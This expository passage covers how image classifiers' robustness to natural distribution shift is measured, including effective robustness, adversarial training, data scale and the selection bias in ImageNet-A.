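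Croce and colleagues say their conclusions agree with those of Taori's team, although one of their results seems at first to show the opposite. On CIFAR-10, models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on changed images. But these models often had higher standard accuracy as well, and Croce and colleagues did not subtract the gain expected from that, so the two results are compatible.

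The strongest link between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural change came from video. Taori and colleagues scored models by their worst answer among neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Models with adversarial training did better than expected from their standard accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But among networks of one common design, adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy so much that the original networks were still the better choice, and relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points.

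Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were modest. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data alone did not guarantee a gain. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23.

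The way researchers choose images can also affect which models a test can rank. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, so the test could hardly distinguish among them. Above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with standard accuracy. A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on its relation to the network used to select the images.

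Effective robustness similarly depends on the models used to fit the curve β. Taori and colleagues used models trained on the standard ImageNet data, and they note that a model's other properties may affect what one should expect of it. If a company trains a model on a large part of the web, the training data may include many photographs like those in the "changed" test set. High effective robustness would then show that the conditions were familiar to the model, and its users would still need to test it on unfamiliar ones.
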